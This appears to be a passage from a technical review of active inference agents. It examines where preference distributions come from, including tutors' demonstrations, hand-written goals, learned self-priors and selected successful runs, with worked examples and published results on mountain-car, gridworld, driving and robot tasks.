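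In an appendix to the same paper, Çatal and colleagues replaced the five drives with a reward of 1 for reaching the top. They turned this reward into a $C$ centred on the summit from step 100 onwards, and the imagined runs that reached the top again had the lowest scores. The agent's model and a preference for the end state were therefore enough to pick out the runs that reverse first, as in van de Laar and de Vries's experiment. For this version, however, Çatal and colleagues show only the scores of imagined runs, not a trained policy.

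The drives seem to have supplied two smaller things, the timing of the goal and its encoding in the agent's internal state. In the reward version, the designer chose step 100, and somebody who had never seen the task solved would have had to guess it. No policy can meet a deadline that is too early, and a deadline beyond the planning horizon has no effect on the agent's choice. The internal state consisted of eight numbers that a neural network had learned to use, and a person couldn't have known which combination stood for being parked at the summit. Once someone has driven there, the model can compute the numbers.

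A single bell-shaped distribution can be a poor summary of several drives when the drives differ. If half of a tutor's runs pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average run goes straight into it. The mountain car has only one sensible route from a given starting point, so this experiment didn't test for this problem.

### A preference for the end state alone

Çatal, Verbelen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Perception and Planning with Deep Active Inference*, used only the last moment of a single drive by the tutor. They set $C$ to a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, centred on the agent's internal state at that moment. Unlike the earlier $C$, this one applied at every time step. The agent could throttle left or right and change direction every 30 steps. It planned 90 steps ahead, so it had eight possible plans.

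The preference favoured the wrong plan. When the agent started from rest at −0.5, the plan with the smallest divergence from $C$ began by driving right, directly at the hill. Divergence is summed over all time steps, and moving away from the summit early on added more divergence than reaching it at the end removed.

A made-up three-step example shows how this happens. Suppose the direct plan gets the car fairly close to the target, where it gets stuck, while the other plan reverses first and reaches the target at the last step. If the agent's predictions have the same spread as $C$, the divergence at each step is half the square of the distance in standard deviations.

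| Plan | Distance from target at each step | Divergence, summit preferred at every step | Divergence, summit preferred at the last step only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight at the hill | 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| Reverse first | 1.3, 0.6, 0 | 1.03 | 0 |

With the constant preference, the agent selects the plan that never arrives, but it selects the one that does if the preference is timed. Looking ahead a fourth step would also help, because the stuck car adds another 0.32 and the parked car adds nothing. The totals become 1.21 and 1.03, and the agent reverses. A preference for the end state can therefore be enough, but only if the agent applies it late or plans well beyond the moment of arrival.

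Çatal and colleagues got their 2020 agent to reverse by changing the weight of the other part of its score, the ambiguity:

$$G = \text{risk} + \frac{1}{\rho}\,\text{ambiguity}$$

At $\rho = 0.1$, ambiguity counts ten times as much as usual. In one version of the task, the car started with a random velocity that the agent couldn't see. Driving right reached the summit only if the car was already moving fast enough, while reversing first got there more predictably. The agent drove right with $\rho$ above 1 and reversed first with $\rho = 0.1$. When the car started from rest, the agent's predictions were much more certain and the ambiguity terms were about ten times smaller, but the agent still reversed first at $\rho = 0.1$.

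In the made-up example, reversing scores 0.14 worse than driving straight. If driving straight is more ambiguous by 0.05, the agent still drives straight at $\rho = 1$. At $\rho = 0.1$, the difference in ambiguity counts as 0.5, which outweighs the 0.14, so the agent reverses.

The agent therefore reversed because the result would be more predictable, and in this task the more predictable plan happened to succeed. If the route to the goal were less predictable, the same weight would bias the agent against it. Çatal and colleagues found the value 0.1 by trying it on the mountain car, so part of the solution came from tuning rather than from the tutor. They also warn that the width of $C$ is hard to choose. A narrow $C$ makes the risk so large that ambiguity no longer affects the choice, while a wide one gives a high probability to neighbouring states where the car can get stuck.

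Another mountain-car experiment, this one without a tutor, ran into the same difficulty. *Online reinforcement learning with sparse rewards through an active inference capsule* (2021) reports that a prior based only on the final goal makes the objective less clear when the agent plans over short windows. It recommends a reward function as a simple, indirect way to express a more complex prior. As with the graded preferences of Paul and colleagues, an agent that plans only a short way ahead needs some information about the route. A tutor's run can provide this information if the method keeps more than the last state.

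### Preferring the tutor's next observation

Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, keep the whole demonstration. They call a single preference for the goal a global preference, which they say is a poor guide for the mountain car because the car has to move away from the goal first. Their method, prior preference learning, trains a neural network to predict the tutor's next observation from the current one, which gives a local preference, $C(o_{t+1} \mid o_t)$. At the bottom of the valley it might favour moving left, and halfway up the right-hand hill at full speed it would favour carrying on.

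Shin and colleagues then show that an agent can pursue this preference with ordinary reinforcement learning. Expected free energy is a sum over future steps, so they write the score of an action as one step's contribution plus the score of whatever follows. This has the same structure as the equation that defines long-term value in reinforcement learning. The reward for one step is

$$R_t = \ln C(o_{t+1} \mid o_t) + \ln \frac{q(s_{t+1} \mid o_{t+1})}{p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}$$

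The first term is high when the agent's next observation is one the tutor would probably have seen. If a tutor in the same position would have moved left nine times in ten and right once, moving left earns $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, more than moving right. The second term compares the agent's belief $q$ about the new state after it observes with its prediction $p$ beforehand, and on average it equals the information the agent gains about the hidden state. An agent that maximises the sum of these rewards minimises expected free energy without having to score action sequences one by one.

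Like GAIL, this method limits compounding error by letting the agent practise in the environment. Practice doesn't remove the problem, because the preference network still extrapolates in places the tutor never visited.

The tutors were agents that other people had already trained by reinforcement learning and published in an online collection, so the human information about the task came from the reward functions used to train those agents. Shin and colleagues trained each preference network on 5,000 pairs of successive observations and averaged their results over 50 runs.

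On the mountain car, the agent with the learned preference did much better than the one with a global preference, which learned very little. On CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole balanced, the global preference also worked, though more slowly. This fits the explanation, because a cart that should stay near its starting point can pursue its goal directly. The paper's table and text number the variants of the method differently, so these comparisons rely on the text's descriptions.

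Shin and colleagues also compared their method with behaviour cloning and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Their method did better than the maximum-entropy method on the mountain car and CartPole, with far fewer episodes. However, the maximum-entropy method had to divide the state space into cells, which may have put it at a disadvantage, and it didn't learn at all on a third task with more dimensions. Cloning matched the new method on the mountain car and beat it on CartPole, even though cloning involves no practice in the environment. On tasks this simple, with this much data, turning the demonstrations into a preference had no measurable benefit over copying the actions.

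Removing the information term made little difference, and on CartPole the agent learned faster at first without it, probably because the term is unreliable until the agent has a decent model. This term is supposed to drive exploration in active inference, so the method's success here is little evidence that expected free energy is better than a plain reward for resembling the tutor.

The other comparison removed the tutor's runs from the agent's training data. In the full version, the agent learned its model and its action scores partly from these runs, which had to include actions because a model of how actions change states can't be fitted without them. The agent did worse without this data on the mountain car and on Acrobot, a task with a two-part swinging arm. The best results on these tasks therefore used the tutor's actions, although the preference itself needs only observations.

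Shin and colleagues say that their reward solves a known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which is ill-posed because many different rewards explain the same behaviour. Their reward does give a single answer, but it does so by equating what is wanted with what the tutor would have observed next. The network doesn't represent that the car reverses in order to reach the summit, so, like methods that match the tutor's behaviour, it can produce the wrong behaviour in a car with a different engine. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that training is unstable and that they tested only simple environments.

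### Inferring a driver's beliefs and preferences together

All these methods assume that the agent's model of the world comes from somewhere other than the tutor's choices. But human drivers act on their own models, which may be wrong. In *World Model Learning From Demonstrations With Active Inference*, Wei, Garcia and colleagues (2023) therefore inferred both the drivers' models and their preferences from drone footage of highway traffic. The footage showed 1,027 cars following other cars, for 13 seconds on average, and the researchers calculated each driver's accelerations from changes in velocity.

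They assumed that each driver is an active inference agent with some world model, whose parameters they call $\theta_1$, and some preference distribution, with parameters $\theta_2$. Given both, they could calculate the driver's belief $b_t$ at each moment, the expected free energy of each action and hence the probability of each action. They then looked for the parameters that gave the recorded actions the highest probability:

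$$\max_{\theta_1,\theta_2} \sum_{i}\sum_{t} \ln \pi_{\theta}(a_{t,i} \mid b_{t,i}), \qquad \pi_\theta(a \mid b) = \frac{\exp(-G_\theta(b,a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(-G_\theta(b,a'))}$$

The sum runs over drivers $i$ and times $t$. The objective is the same as in behaviour cloning, but the policy must be one that some combination of beliefs and preferences would produce. The fitting alternates between adjusting the parameters and recalculating $G$. Since the beliefs needn't be accurate, the method can attribute a driver's late braking to misjudging the distance rather than to a preference for being close. It can also choose the wrong explanation, because an unusual preference and a mistaken belief may lead to the same braking.

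Wei and colleagues compared how well the fitted active inference agents and behaviour cloning predicted the recorded drivers' accelerations. The active inference agents were wrong by 0.11 to 0.14 m/s² on average. The best cloned policy was wrong by 0.08 m/s², but its error rose to 0.135 m/s² when it used another set of input features.

They also let the agents drive in a simulator behind replays of the real lead cars, in 15 situations kept out of training. No agent hit the car in front. On average, the agents were 1.37 metres from the centre of the lane and finished 13 metres from where the human driver had. In some runs, however, an agent left its lane and did not return. Its average distance from the centre of the lane over the run could reach 15 metres, and it could finish up to 100 metres from where the human driver had. The agents' scores on predicting accelerations did not indicate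 that this would happen.

The agents didn't recover because their learned models gave almost no chance of moving from undesirable states to desirable ones. When an agent left the lane, its expected free energy rose sharply, so it had learned that it was in an undesirable state. But even with a correct preference, no action looked better than any other. The recorded drivers hardly ever left their lanes, so the recordings contained almost no examples of returning to one. Compounding error in cloning also comes from a lack of data off the tutor's path, but a clone lacks data about which action to take there, while these agents lacked data about what their actions would do.

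The undesirable states also had the most variable observations. Wei and colleagues conclude that this variability did more to make a state undesirable than the state's distance from the preferred states. Someone who looked only at the learned preference distribution would therefore misjudge what the agent avoided.

Some agents initially received their distance from each edge of the lane as input. Wei and colleagues replaced this with quantities from a theory of steering in which drivers watch one point on the road a fixed distance ahead and another further away. For these points, they used the centre of the lane 30 metres ahead and the lead car. Agents with these inputs strayed noticeably less, although they were no better at predicting accelerations. Human knowledge about driving therefore entered through the choice of features as well as the recordings. A penalty that encouraged the agents'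 models to fit the observations more closely made no noticeable difference to their driving.

Wei, McDonald and colleagues (2023), in *An Active Inference Model of Car Following*, applied a similar method to a simpler task in which the agent controls only its speed. Using 1,254 recordings from a Chinese highway, they trained the agent on traffic in one direction and tested it on traffic in the other. It predicted drivers' accelerations significantly better than the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula based on desired speed and distance. In three out of four evaluations, it was about as accurate as two neural networks trained by behavior cloning.

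This approach is therefore justified more by what people can learn from the fitted model than by its accuracy. Wei and colleagues could trace individual actions back to the agent's beliefs, and they used pictures of the learned distributions to find and correct errors caused by a shortage of data. Doing the same with a cloned network is much harder. The researchers also withheld the car's own speed from both kinds of learner. A driver's acceleration changes little from one moment to the next, so a network that can work out the last action often learns to repeat it, which matches recorded driving well but leads to bad driving when the network controls the car.

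According to *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (2026), active inference models of driving now extend to lane-keeping, collision avoidance and junctions. The paper adds a representation of the driver's emotional state.

### Five demonstrations and a task reward

The methods described so far learned from either a handful of drives in a toy problem or large sets of recordings. Robot demonstrations are hard to collect. In *Optimizing Neurorobot Policy under Limited Demonstration Data through Preference Regret*, Nguyen, Song and colleagues (2026) gave their agent only five for each task. They call the approach "master your own expertise", or MYOE, because the agent also learns from its own successes.

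The agent learns two predictors. One is a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. The other predicts the next preferred state from the goal and the previous preferred state, without using actions. This second predictor trains only on successful runs, from either the tutor or the agent. It is a mixture of several distributions, so it can represent different routes to the same goal separately instead of averaging a left-hand and a right-hand route.

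While planning, the agent compares the two predictions. It calculates the reward $r^o$ that it expects in the states it would reach and the reward $r^p$ that it would expect in the preferred states, and scores each imagined step by

$$R = r^o - (r^p - r^o) + \alpha H$$

The bracketed term is the *preference regret*, the reward the agent misses by not being in the preferred state. $H$ is the entropy of the agent's prediction of its next state, which encourages exploration, and $\alpha$ is about 0.0003. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the regret draws the agent towards good demonstrations and lets it depart from poor ones.

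The formula supports the second half of this argument better than the first. Without the entropy, it equals $2r^o - r^p$. If the preferred run earns a reward of 1, a plan that also earns 1 scores 1, and a plan that earns nothing scores −1. If the preferred run earns nothing, the same two plans score 2 and 0. The difference is 2 in both cases, so the demonstration shifts the scores without changing which plan is better. The regret also depends only on reward, so an agent that earns as much as the tutor in a completely different way is not penalized.

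Since the agent's planned actions aren't an input to the preferred run, $r^p$ should be much the same whatever the agent does. The tutor's influence on behaviour probably comes mostly through other parts of the design. The policy network receives the preferred state as an input, which indicates where a successful run would go next. The training objective also includes a behaviour cloning term, which directly penalises choosing different actions from the tutor's on the demonstrated steps, so the agent doesn't work out its actions entirely by itself.

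Nguyen and colleagues tested the agent on 32 simulated manipulation tasks, such as opening a microwave, pressing a button and pulling a coffee cup. Each agent practised for a million steps and rarely received a reward. In the largest group of tasks, the five demonstrations came to about 1,000 steps, a thousandth of the agent's own experience. Nguyen and colleagues also added changes of goal and random disturbances to the tasks, which made simple copying less likely to work.

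They compared MYOE with six other methods that had the same five demonstrations and about the same number of parameters. Three were reinforcement learners with an added imitation term. One used DreamerV3, which plans with a learned world model, and two used PPO, a common algorithm without a world model. The other three were cloning methods that also trained on their own successful runs. The table averages the success rates the paper gives for individual tasks.

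| Method | Average success over 32 tasks |
|---|---|
| MYOE | 88% |
| DreamerV3 with cloning | 52% |
| Cloning with a variational autoencoder | 44% |
| Cloning, basic version | 34% |
| Cloning with a recurrent network | 34% |
| PPO with adversarial imitation | 10% |
| PPO with cloning | 7% |

MYOE had or tied for the highest success rate on every task, and it succeeded at least 94 per cent of the time on 24 of them. DreamerV3 with cloning is the most informative comparison because it also has a world model. It came within two percentage points of MYOE on 12 tasks but never succeeded on 11 others. Something in MYOE's design helped on those 11, but the tables compare whole methods, so they don't show whether it was the regret, the preferred states as input or the extra training on successful runs.

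The average also hides some weak results. MYOE succeeded 8 per cent of the time at inserting a peg from the side, 30 per cent at pushing a ball into a goal and 36 per cent at reaching for a target. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the ball is too small in the camera image for the agent to learn from. Each figure comes from only four training runs, which matters most when results vary between runs. On the microwave task, for instance, the success rate was 75 per cent with a standard deviation of 43 points, which is what three perfect runs and one complete failure would give.

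The tests on physical robots were much smaller. Each agent had five ten-step demonstrations and 125 practice episodes. Some of the demonstrations were deliberately poor, with the tutor shaking the arm before picking up a block. MYOE succeeded at block picking 89 per cent of the time, compared with 78 to 81 per cent for the three alternatives. It succeeded at moving a second robot's arm to a target 34 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for PPO with cloning, 17 per cent for DreamerV3 with cloning and zero for the recurrent cloning method. Both MYOE and PPO had a standard deviation of 11 points over four runs, so MYOE's five-point lead could easily be chance. PPO had been the weakest method in simulation, which suggests that MYOE's large simulated advantage doesn't carry over directly to robots with so little practice.

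MYOE depends on the task reward throughout. The agent learns to predict the reward, plans to obtain it and needs to know which of its runs succeeded before it can use them as further examples. A person therefore has to specify success in advance as well as demonstrate the task. But the reward also lets the agent improve on a poor tutor, which none of the mountain-car methods could do from the tutor's states alone.

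## Where preferences come from when there is no tutor

Without a tutor, an active inference agent still needs a preference distribution $C$ that favours some outcomes over others. Sajid and colleagues gave one of their FrozenLake agents equal preferences for all outcomes, and it fell into the hole about as often as it reached the goal. Both outcomes were equally informative, because finding either one revealed the location of the other. Once such an agent knows the layout, it has nothing left to learn and its behaviour becomes aimless.

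A designer can write the preferences $C$ by hand, or a program can compute them from what the agent experiences or from the agent's runs that pass a test. People make some of the decisions in every case, but which ones they make depends on the method. Some methods can produce preferences that nobody intended.

### Preferences written by the designer

Torresan and colleagues compared four ways of writing preferences for the same task. A *hard* goal puts nearly all the probability in $C$ on one state. A *soft* goal spreads it over several states, with more on those nearer the target. The designer can keep either kind fixed throughout a run or set *intermediate goals*, using a different $C$ for each time step so that the preferred states form a route.

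The agents had to reach the far corner of the three-by-three grid described earlier. Each episode had five time steps including the start, just enough for the four moves required. The agents could see which square they were on but had to learn where each action led. For each kind of preference, Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents for 200 episodes.

| Preferences | What the designer specified | Result |
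|---|---|---|
| Hard, with intermediate goals | One square for each time step | Every agent reached the corner in every episode from the eighth onwards |
| Soft, with intermediate goals | One square for each time step, with some preference for its neighbours | Slower to learn, with occasional failures even after episode 17 |
| Soft, final goal only | The corner, with more preference for nearer squares | A sharp drop around episode 50, then at least 60% of agents succeeded in most episodes |
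| Hard, final goal only | The corner | Similar, with a smaller drop but slightly fewer successes overall |

Without intermediate goals, the soft-goal agents reached the corner 15 per cent of the time and the hard-goal agents 14.2 per cent. These figures are probably shares of time steps, which would explain why they are so low. An agent needs four moves to reach the corner, so it can be there for at most one step in five. If so, the two groups would have succeeded in about 75 and 71 per cent of episodes, a small difference between groups of ten agents.

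Agents with intermediate goals learned less about the grid. They settled on one of the six successful routes and seldom tried anything else, so they had little experience of where other actions led. The agents without intermediate goals made more mistakes but eventually found all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that these agents might cope better if something blocked a route, but didn't test this.

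The agents with hard intermediate goals succeeded every time, which is weak evidence that they could plan, because intermediate goals contain information about the route, as do the graded preferences of Paul and colleagues. In this case, the goals listed every square on the route, as a film of a tutor crossing the grid would.

### When an untried route scores better than a known one

The sharp drop around episode 50 comes from the way the agents calculate risk, the divergence of predicted states from preferred ones. Suppose $C$ gives the corner a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. An agent that is certain to be on one of those eight squares at some time step has a risk of $\ln(1/0.01)$, or 4.6, for that step. If the agent has no idea where it will be, it gives each of the nine squares a probability of 1/9, and the risk is

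$$\frac{1}{9}\ln\frac{1/9}{0.92} + \frac{8}{9}\ln\frac{1/9}{0.01} \approx 1.9$$

So the agent's risk is lower when it doesn't know where it will be than when it knows it will be in the wrong place. Even on a successful route, the agent spends its first three moves in the wrong place, because $C$ encodes a preference for the corner at every step. The table shows the total risk over all four moves.

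| Policy | Predicted squares | Risk, corner preferred at every step | Risk, hard intermediate goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known success | Three other squares, then the corner | 13.9 | 0.3 |
| Known failure | Never the corner | 18.4 | 4.9 to 18.4 |
| Untried | Any square, with equal probability | 7.6 | 7.6 |

With only a final goal, the untried policy has a lower risk than the one the agent knows will work. With hard intermediate goals, the successful policy has by far the lowest risk because it matches the preferred square at every step.

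The effect corrects itself only through failed episodes. Once the agent has tried a bad route and knows where it leads, the route's risk rises from 7.6 to 18.4. Torresan and colleagues describe this as a hidden drive to explore, in addition to the novelty terms meant to provide one. Another part of their agents' score penalises policies with very uncertain predictions, which reduced the problem but did not remove it.

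They also recommend soft goals to limit the effect, but softening the goal doesn't help in this example. If each extra move from the corner makes a square 2.7 times less preferred, the successful route has a risk of 9.3 and the untried one 2.5, so the gap is slightly wider than before. Real agents are rarely completely uncertain about where a policy leads, so soft goals may work better in practice.

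A designer can also cause trouble by leaving out a preference. Sajid and colleagues varied the preferences in FrozenLake, where the agent knew that the goal was on one of two squares and the hole on the other. When the agent had only a preference against the hole, it avoided both squares and moved around until it reached the limit of 15 moves. When it had only a preference for the goal, it reached the goal almost every time, in about three moves. The experiment's two reinforcement learners behaved in much the same way when given equivalent rewards. Torresan and colleagues conclude that writing a preference distribution is in effect the same as designing a reward function. They match hard goals with sparse rewards, soft goals with dense rewards, and intermediate goals with reward shaping, in which a designer adds rewards for progress.

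### Preferring whatever happens often

If a designer can't say what the agent should prefer, Sajid and colleagues propose that the agent learn its preferences from experience. The agent keeps a count $\alpha_{t,i}$ of how often it has observed each outcome $i$ at each time step $t$. Its preference for an outcome is that outcome's share of the total:

$$C_t(i) = \frac{\alpha_{t,i}}{\sum_j \alpha_{t,j}}$$

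All the counts start at 1, so the preferences start out equal. The counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a set of probabilities. Statisticians use the same formula to estimate how often each outcome occurs. Using this estimate as $C$ is unusual, and it makes the agent try to bring about whatever has happened to it most often.

In FrozenLake, the agent observes a positive, neutral or negative score at each step. Suppose it falls into the hole at step 4 of its first episode and each observation adds 1 to a count. Its preferences for step 4 are then 1/2 for a negative score and 1/4 for each of the other two. At that step, a plan certain to put it in the hole has a risk of $\ln 2$, and a plan certain to reach the goal has a risk of $\ln 4$. If the agent considers only that step and $\gamma = 1$, it is therefore twice as likely to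 choose the plan that leads to the hole as the one that leads to the goal.

The hole also traps the agent, which then observes the same negative score until the episode ends, so the counts for all the later steps change in the same way. If the agent plans over three of these steps, the hole becomes eight times as likely as the goal. Over all twelve steps from the fourth to the fifteenth, it becomes about 4,000 times as likely. A single accident can become a strong preference, and the agent adds to the counts each time it acts on that preference.

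In simulations by Sajid and colleagues, some agents met the hole first and came to seek holes, while others repeatedly reached the goal, which holds a Frisbee, and came to seek Frisbees. In another version, the agent learned about the lake and its own preferences at the same time. At first its curiosity made every location attractive, but after five trials it went straight to the hole.

Sajid and colleagues count an agent as successful if it learns a consistent set of behaviours and keeps to it, so they don't regard the hole-seeking agents as failures. They describe such an agent as observing its own behaviour and concluding that it is the sort of creature that enjoys holes. But they acknowledge that a person with a specific problem to solve wouldn't want an agent to develop "ulterior motives".

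The designers' decisions affected these agents' preference for holes, although nobody chose that preference for them. They made the hole inescapable and let the agent keep recording observations while it was trapped. If it could have climbed out after one step, the first fall would have changed the counts for only that step. The designers also had the agent count at each time step. An agent that instead counted the squares it visited over a whole episode could have developed different preferences from the same experience.

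This rule is useful when what usually happens is also what people want. For example, an agent that watches a well-run factory for a year will prefer normal temperatures and pressures and will act to restore them when something goes wrong. Its preferences will be good because the people who ran the factory were good at it. Although they weren't trying to demonstrate anything, the agent's records of their work serve the same purpose as a tutor's recordings.

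### A sticker on the arm

In *Emergence of Goal-Directed Behaviors via Active Inference with Self-Prior*, Kim, Kanazawa and colleagues (2025) used a similar rule to model how infants begin to act on purpose. Infants reach for things that touch them, even without a reward. Kim and colleagues wanted a model that would do the same without a designer specifying reaching as a goal. They point out that removing the reward isn't enough if the designer then supplies a fixed preference, because the agent still hasn't generated the goal itself.

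Kim and colleagues' agent instead learns a *self-prior*, a probability distribution over its own sensations based on how often it has experienced each one. Because the agent has mostly felt its bare arm, the sensation of a sticker on its left arm is improbable under the self-prior. They report that the agent then spontaneously reaches for the sticker with its right hand.

Suppose the arm felt bare in 999 of the agent's last 1,000 observations and felt a sticker once. The difference in log preference is $\ln 999$, or about 6.9, so any plan that restores the usual sensation gains that much at each step. To reach for the sticker, the agent also needs a model that predicts how moving its right hand will change what its left arm feels. Kim and colleagues gave the agent an accurate model in a simple version with a few discrete states, but neural networks had to learn the model in a version with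 a more realistic body.

The self-prior treats familiar sensations as desirable, just as the FrozenLake rule does with familiar scores. It produces sensible behaviour here because the agent had previously experienced its arm without a sticker. An agent that had always worn a sticker should try to replace it if it came off. An agent that can't remove the sticker should lose interest in it over time if it keeps updating its self-prior. After about 1,000 more observations, the sticker would be as familiar as the bare arm.

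Kim and colleagues don't propose that an agent learn all its preferences this way. They divide its observations into those that matter for survival, $o^E$, and those that can vary safely, $o^I$, such as touch on the arm. The agent has a fixed preference for the survival-related observations and a learned one for the rest. Leaving out a term that encourages varied actions, the score is

$$G = -\mathbb{E}[\ln C_{\text{fixed}}(o^E)] - \mathbb{E}[\ln C_{\text{self}}(o^I)] - \text{information gain}$$

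This division would prevent an agent from learning to like starvation because it had often been hungry. But the score adds the two preferences, so survival doesn't automatically come first. A dangerous temperature with a preference of 0.01 adds 4.6 to the score, while a harmless but unfamiliar sensation with a preference of 0.001 adds 6.9, so the agent would accept the dangerous temperature to avoid the unfamiliar sensation. A designer would have to make the survival preferences sharp enough to prevent this. The sticker experiments don't test the balance between the two preferences, because Kim and colleagues studied the self-prior on its own.

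The designer also has to decide which sensations belong to which group. This decision is much less specific than the instruction "reach for the sticker", but it still determines which of the agent's habits can become goals. If the designer wrongly classed low battery charge as harmless, a robot that often ran low would learn to prefer a low charge.

### Learning from the runs that succeed

Counting all experiences equally when learning preferences makes common failures attractive to the agent. One remedy is to keep only the experiences that turn out well. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2024) did this in *R-AIF*, with an agent that controls simulated robots from camera images. They considered two simpler sources of preferences unsuitable. An image of the goal is impractical when the goal varies and gives no guidance along the way, and writing a preference distribution over camera images by hand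 is unrealistic.

R-AIF instead trains a network to predict which state should come next, much like the network that Shin and colleagues trained on expert data. After each episode, a program checks whether the agent completed its task and gives every time step a weight $\rho_t$, which is positive if the agent succeeded and negative if it failed. The weight's magnitude is largest at the moment of success, or at the end of a failed episode, and shrinks towards the beginning of the episode.

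The shrinking matters because successful and failed episodes often begin in the same way, and equal weights would count their early states as both good and bad. If the weight shrinks by a tenth with each step back from the end, a state ten steps before a success has about 35 per cent of the full weight, and a state fifty steps before it has about 0.5 per cent. The preference therefore depends mostly on the part of the episode where successful and failed episodes differ.

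In simplified notation, the network learns by minimising

$$L_t = \mathbf{1}[\rho_t > 0]\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q(s_t \mid o_t)\,\|\,p(s_t \mid s_{t-1})] \;-\; \rho_t\,\mathrm{sim}(\hat s_t, s_t)$$

The first term is present only when $\rho_t$ is positive. It trains the network to predict the next state $s_t$ of a successful run from the previous one, without being given the action. In the second term, $\hat s_t$ is the preference network's state and $s_t$ is the state according to the agent's world model. Their similarity ranges from −1 to 1. Training moves the two states closer together when the weight is positive and further apart when it is negative. Because the network predicts a new preferred state at each step, the agent in effect sets its own intermediate goals.

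When the agent plans, it adds the similarity between its predicted state and the preferred state to the task reward, then subtracts the information it expects to gain about its model. Standard expected free energy instead rewards this information gain. Nguyen and colleagues intend the change to favour actions the agent is confident about. They encourage exploration in other ways, including a bonus for states whose future is hard to predict. They report that R-AIF learned faster and more stably than DreamerV3 and two earlier active inference agents.

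The agent in R-AIF still relies on tutors, although the paper describes the preferences as the agent's own. Nguyen and colleagues gave the preference network a small set of imitation data to start with, because an agent that has never succeeded has no successes to learn from. People also supplied the task reward and the test for success.

Selection can also start from random play. In *From Pixels to Planning* (2024), Friston, Heins and others taught agents simple arcade games without recordings of skilled players. The method generates random play, keeps the sequences that lead to reward and builds the agent's model from them. The agent then expects to play as it did in those sequences and chooses actions that fulfil this expectation. The 2009 mountain-car agent acquired its expectations similarly, but an artificial force took the place of selection.

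*Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* (2025), from the same group, describes an agent that starts without a tutor or a model. The agent has to discover the structure of its model, including which states exist, directly from observations. The method first enlarges the model as the agent meets new situations and then reduces it until it contains a set of paths that lead from one goal state to another and avoid costly states. The paper demonstrates this on a small arcade game. People supply much less than they did in most of the earlier experiments, but the rules of the game still determine which states are goals and which are costly.

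### Are selected successes demonstrations?

A selected success has the same form as a demonstration, since it is a recorded run of the wanted behaviour and can include both states and actions. In the three-by-three grid, an agent acting at random succeeds about once in 43 episodes, so a thousand episodes would yield about 23 successful runs. A behaviour cloning program could train on these exactly as it would on recordings of a tutor with no favourite route.

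The main practical difference is that, without a tutor, the agent has to find successful sequences itself. In the earlier example with ten-step sequences, a random agent would need about 175,000 episodes for each success, while a tutor who knew the way could supply one in a single attempt. Methods that start from random play therefore suit tasks where success is fairly common, or where practice takes very little time or computation. The first few successes are usually the hardest to get, because the agent produces more of them as it improves.

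Selected runs also contain less information about what people want. In the earlier example, a robot has to cross a room with a rug in it. A tutor who cares about the rug will walk around it, and a learner can pick this up even if nobody mentions rugs. If the robot instead moves at random and a program keeps every run that reaches the far side, many of those runs will cross the rug. Selected runs reflect only the requirements in the test, while a tutor's runs can also reflect requirements that nobody thought to write down.

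Selection can also make dangerous behaviour look safe. In the goal-floor-hole example, the risky short route reaches the goal eight times in ten, and the safe long route six times in ten. If an agent tries both equally often and keeps only the successes, 57 per cent of the selected runs will use the short route, and none will include a fall into the hole. An agent that copies these runs will favour the short route without any evidence that it is dangerous. R-AIF partly avoids this problem because it also learns from failures. But a pass-or-fail test can't distinguish a fall into the hole from a harmless wait on the floor.

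The success signal therefore largely specifies the goal. In R-AIF it is a function that returns 1 if the agent has reached its goal and 0 otherwise, and in an arcade game it comes from the score. Either way, a person has scored the outcomes, even if the agent later represents those scores as a preference distribution. Any flaw in the scoring carries over into the preferences. For example, a program that selected high-scoring pinball runs would keep the trapped-ball trick of Carey's maximiser as an excellent example.

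### Evolution and bodily needs

Active inference researchers often explain the origin of preferences with biology. An animal can survive only in a limited range of states, and evolution has equipped it to expect and seek those states. A person whose body acted to hold its temperature at 30°C would die, so living people have bodies that maintain about 37°C. On this view, an animal's preferences don't require a designer or a reward signal, because animals with very different preferences left no descendants.

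This explains preferences about temperature, oxygen and food well. It explains less of behaviour than it may seem to, because natural selection favours survival only as far as it helps reproduction. Pacific salmon, for example, swim upstream to spawn and then die. Inherited preferences also reflect past conditions, so a taste for sugar that once helped people survive can now harm them. The theory of evolution also doesn't determine most of what a particular person wants, such as to learn the violin. Kim and colleagues allow for this by dividing preferences into fixed ones for survival and learned ones for everything else.

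Sajid and colleagues argue that an agent can reasonably learn to prefer outcomes it has experienced, because experience shows that they are achievable and compatible with the agent's continued existence. This is plausible for animals, which can learn only from what they survive. In FrozenLake, though, the simulator kept recording after the agent fell into a hole and then put it back at the start. The agent's survival depended on the people running the simulation, so experiencing holes many times was no evidence that holes were good for it.

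The dark room problem, a long-standing objection to the free energy principle, is closely related. An agent that only wants to avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing surprising happens in one. The usual reply is that an animal expects food, company and light, so a dark room would soon surprise it. This assumes the animal already has those expectations. An agent that learned all its preferences by counting would come to prefer the dark room if it spent its early life in one. Torresan and colleagues say that goal-directed behaviour doesn't follow from minimising free energy alone, because someone still has to specify a preference distribution.

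An artificial agent could have needs that resemble an animal's. A robot's battery can run down and its motors can overheat, so a designer could give it fixed preferences for a full charge and a safe temperature. But the robot would have these preferences only because the designer wrote them, not because it inherited them from ancestors that survived by having them. Running out of charge also isn't fatal to a robot, since it can start again once someone plugs it in.

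Engineers could imitate evolution by testing many robots and building each new generation from the best, but they would need another success test to decide which robots are best. Robots selected only for survival might not be useful to anyone. A cleaning robot whose only preference was for a charged battery would never leave the charger, and if it also learned to prefer familiar sensations, its preference for staying there would grow stronger every day. Its designers would have to add a preference for clean floors and decide how to weigh it against battery charge.

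## What each kind of specification leaves undetermined

The cleaning robot's designers might prefer not to write down how much a clean floor is worth. They could show the robot a good cleaner at work and let it learn what matters. The argument for doing so has three premises:

- People can do a task without being able to say what it is for.
- Their behaviour reveals what they want.
- A learner can tell their mistakes from their choices.

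A learner can work from a tutor's demonstrations without anyone stating the goal if people can do things they can't explain, their behaviour reveals what they want, and the learner can recognise the tutor's mistakes. The first assumption clearly holds for many tasks, but the other two are much less clear.

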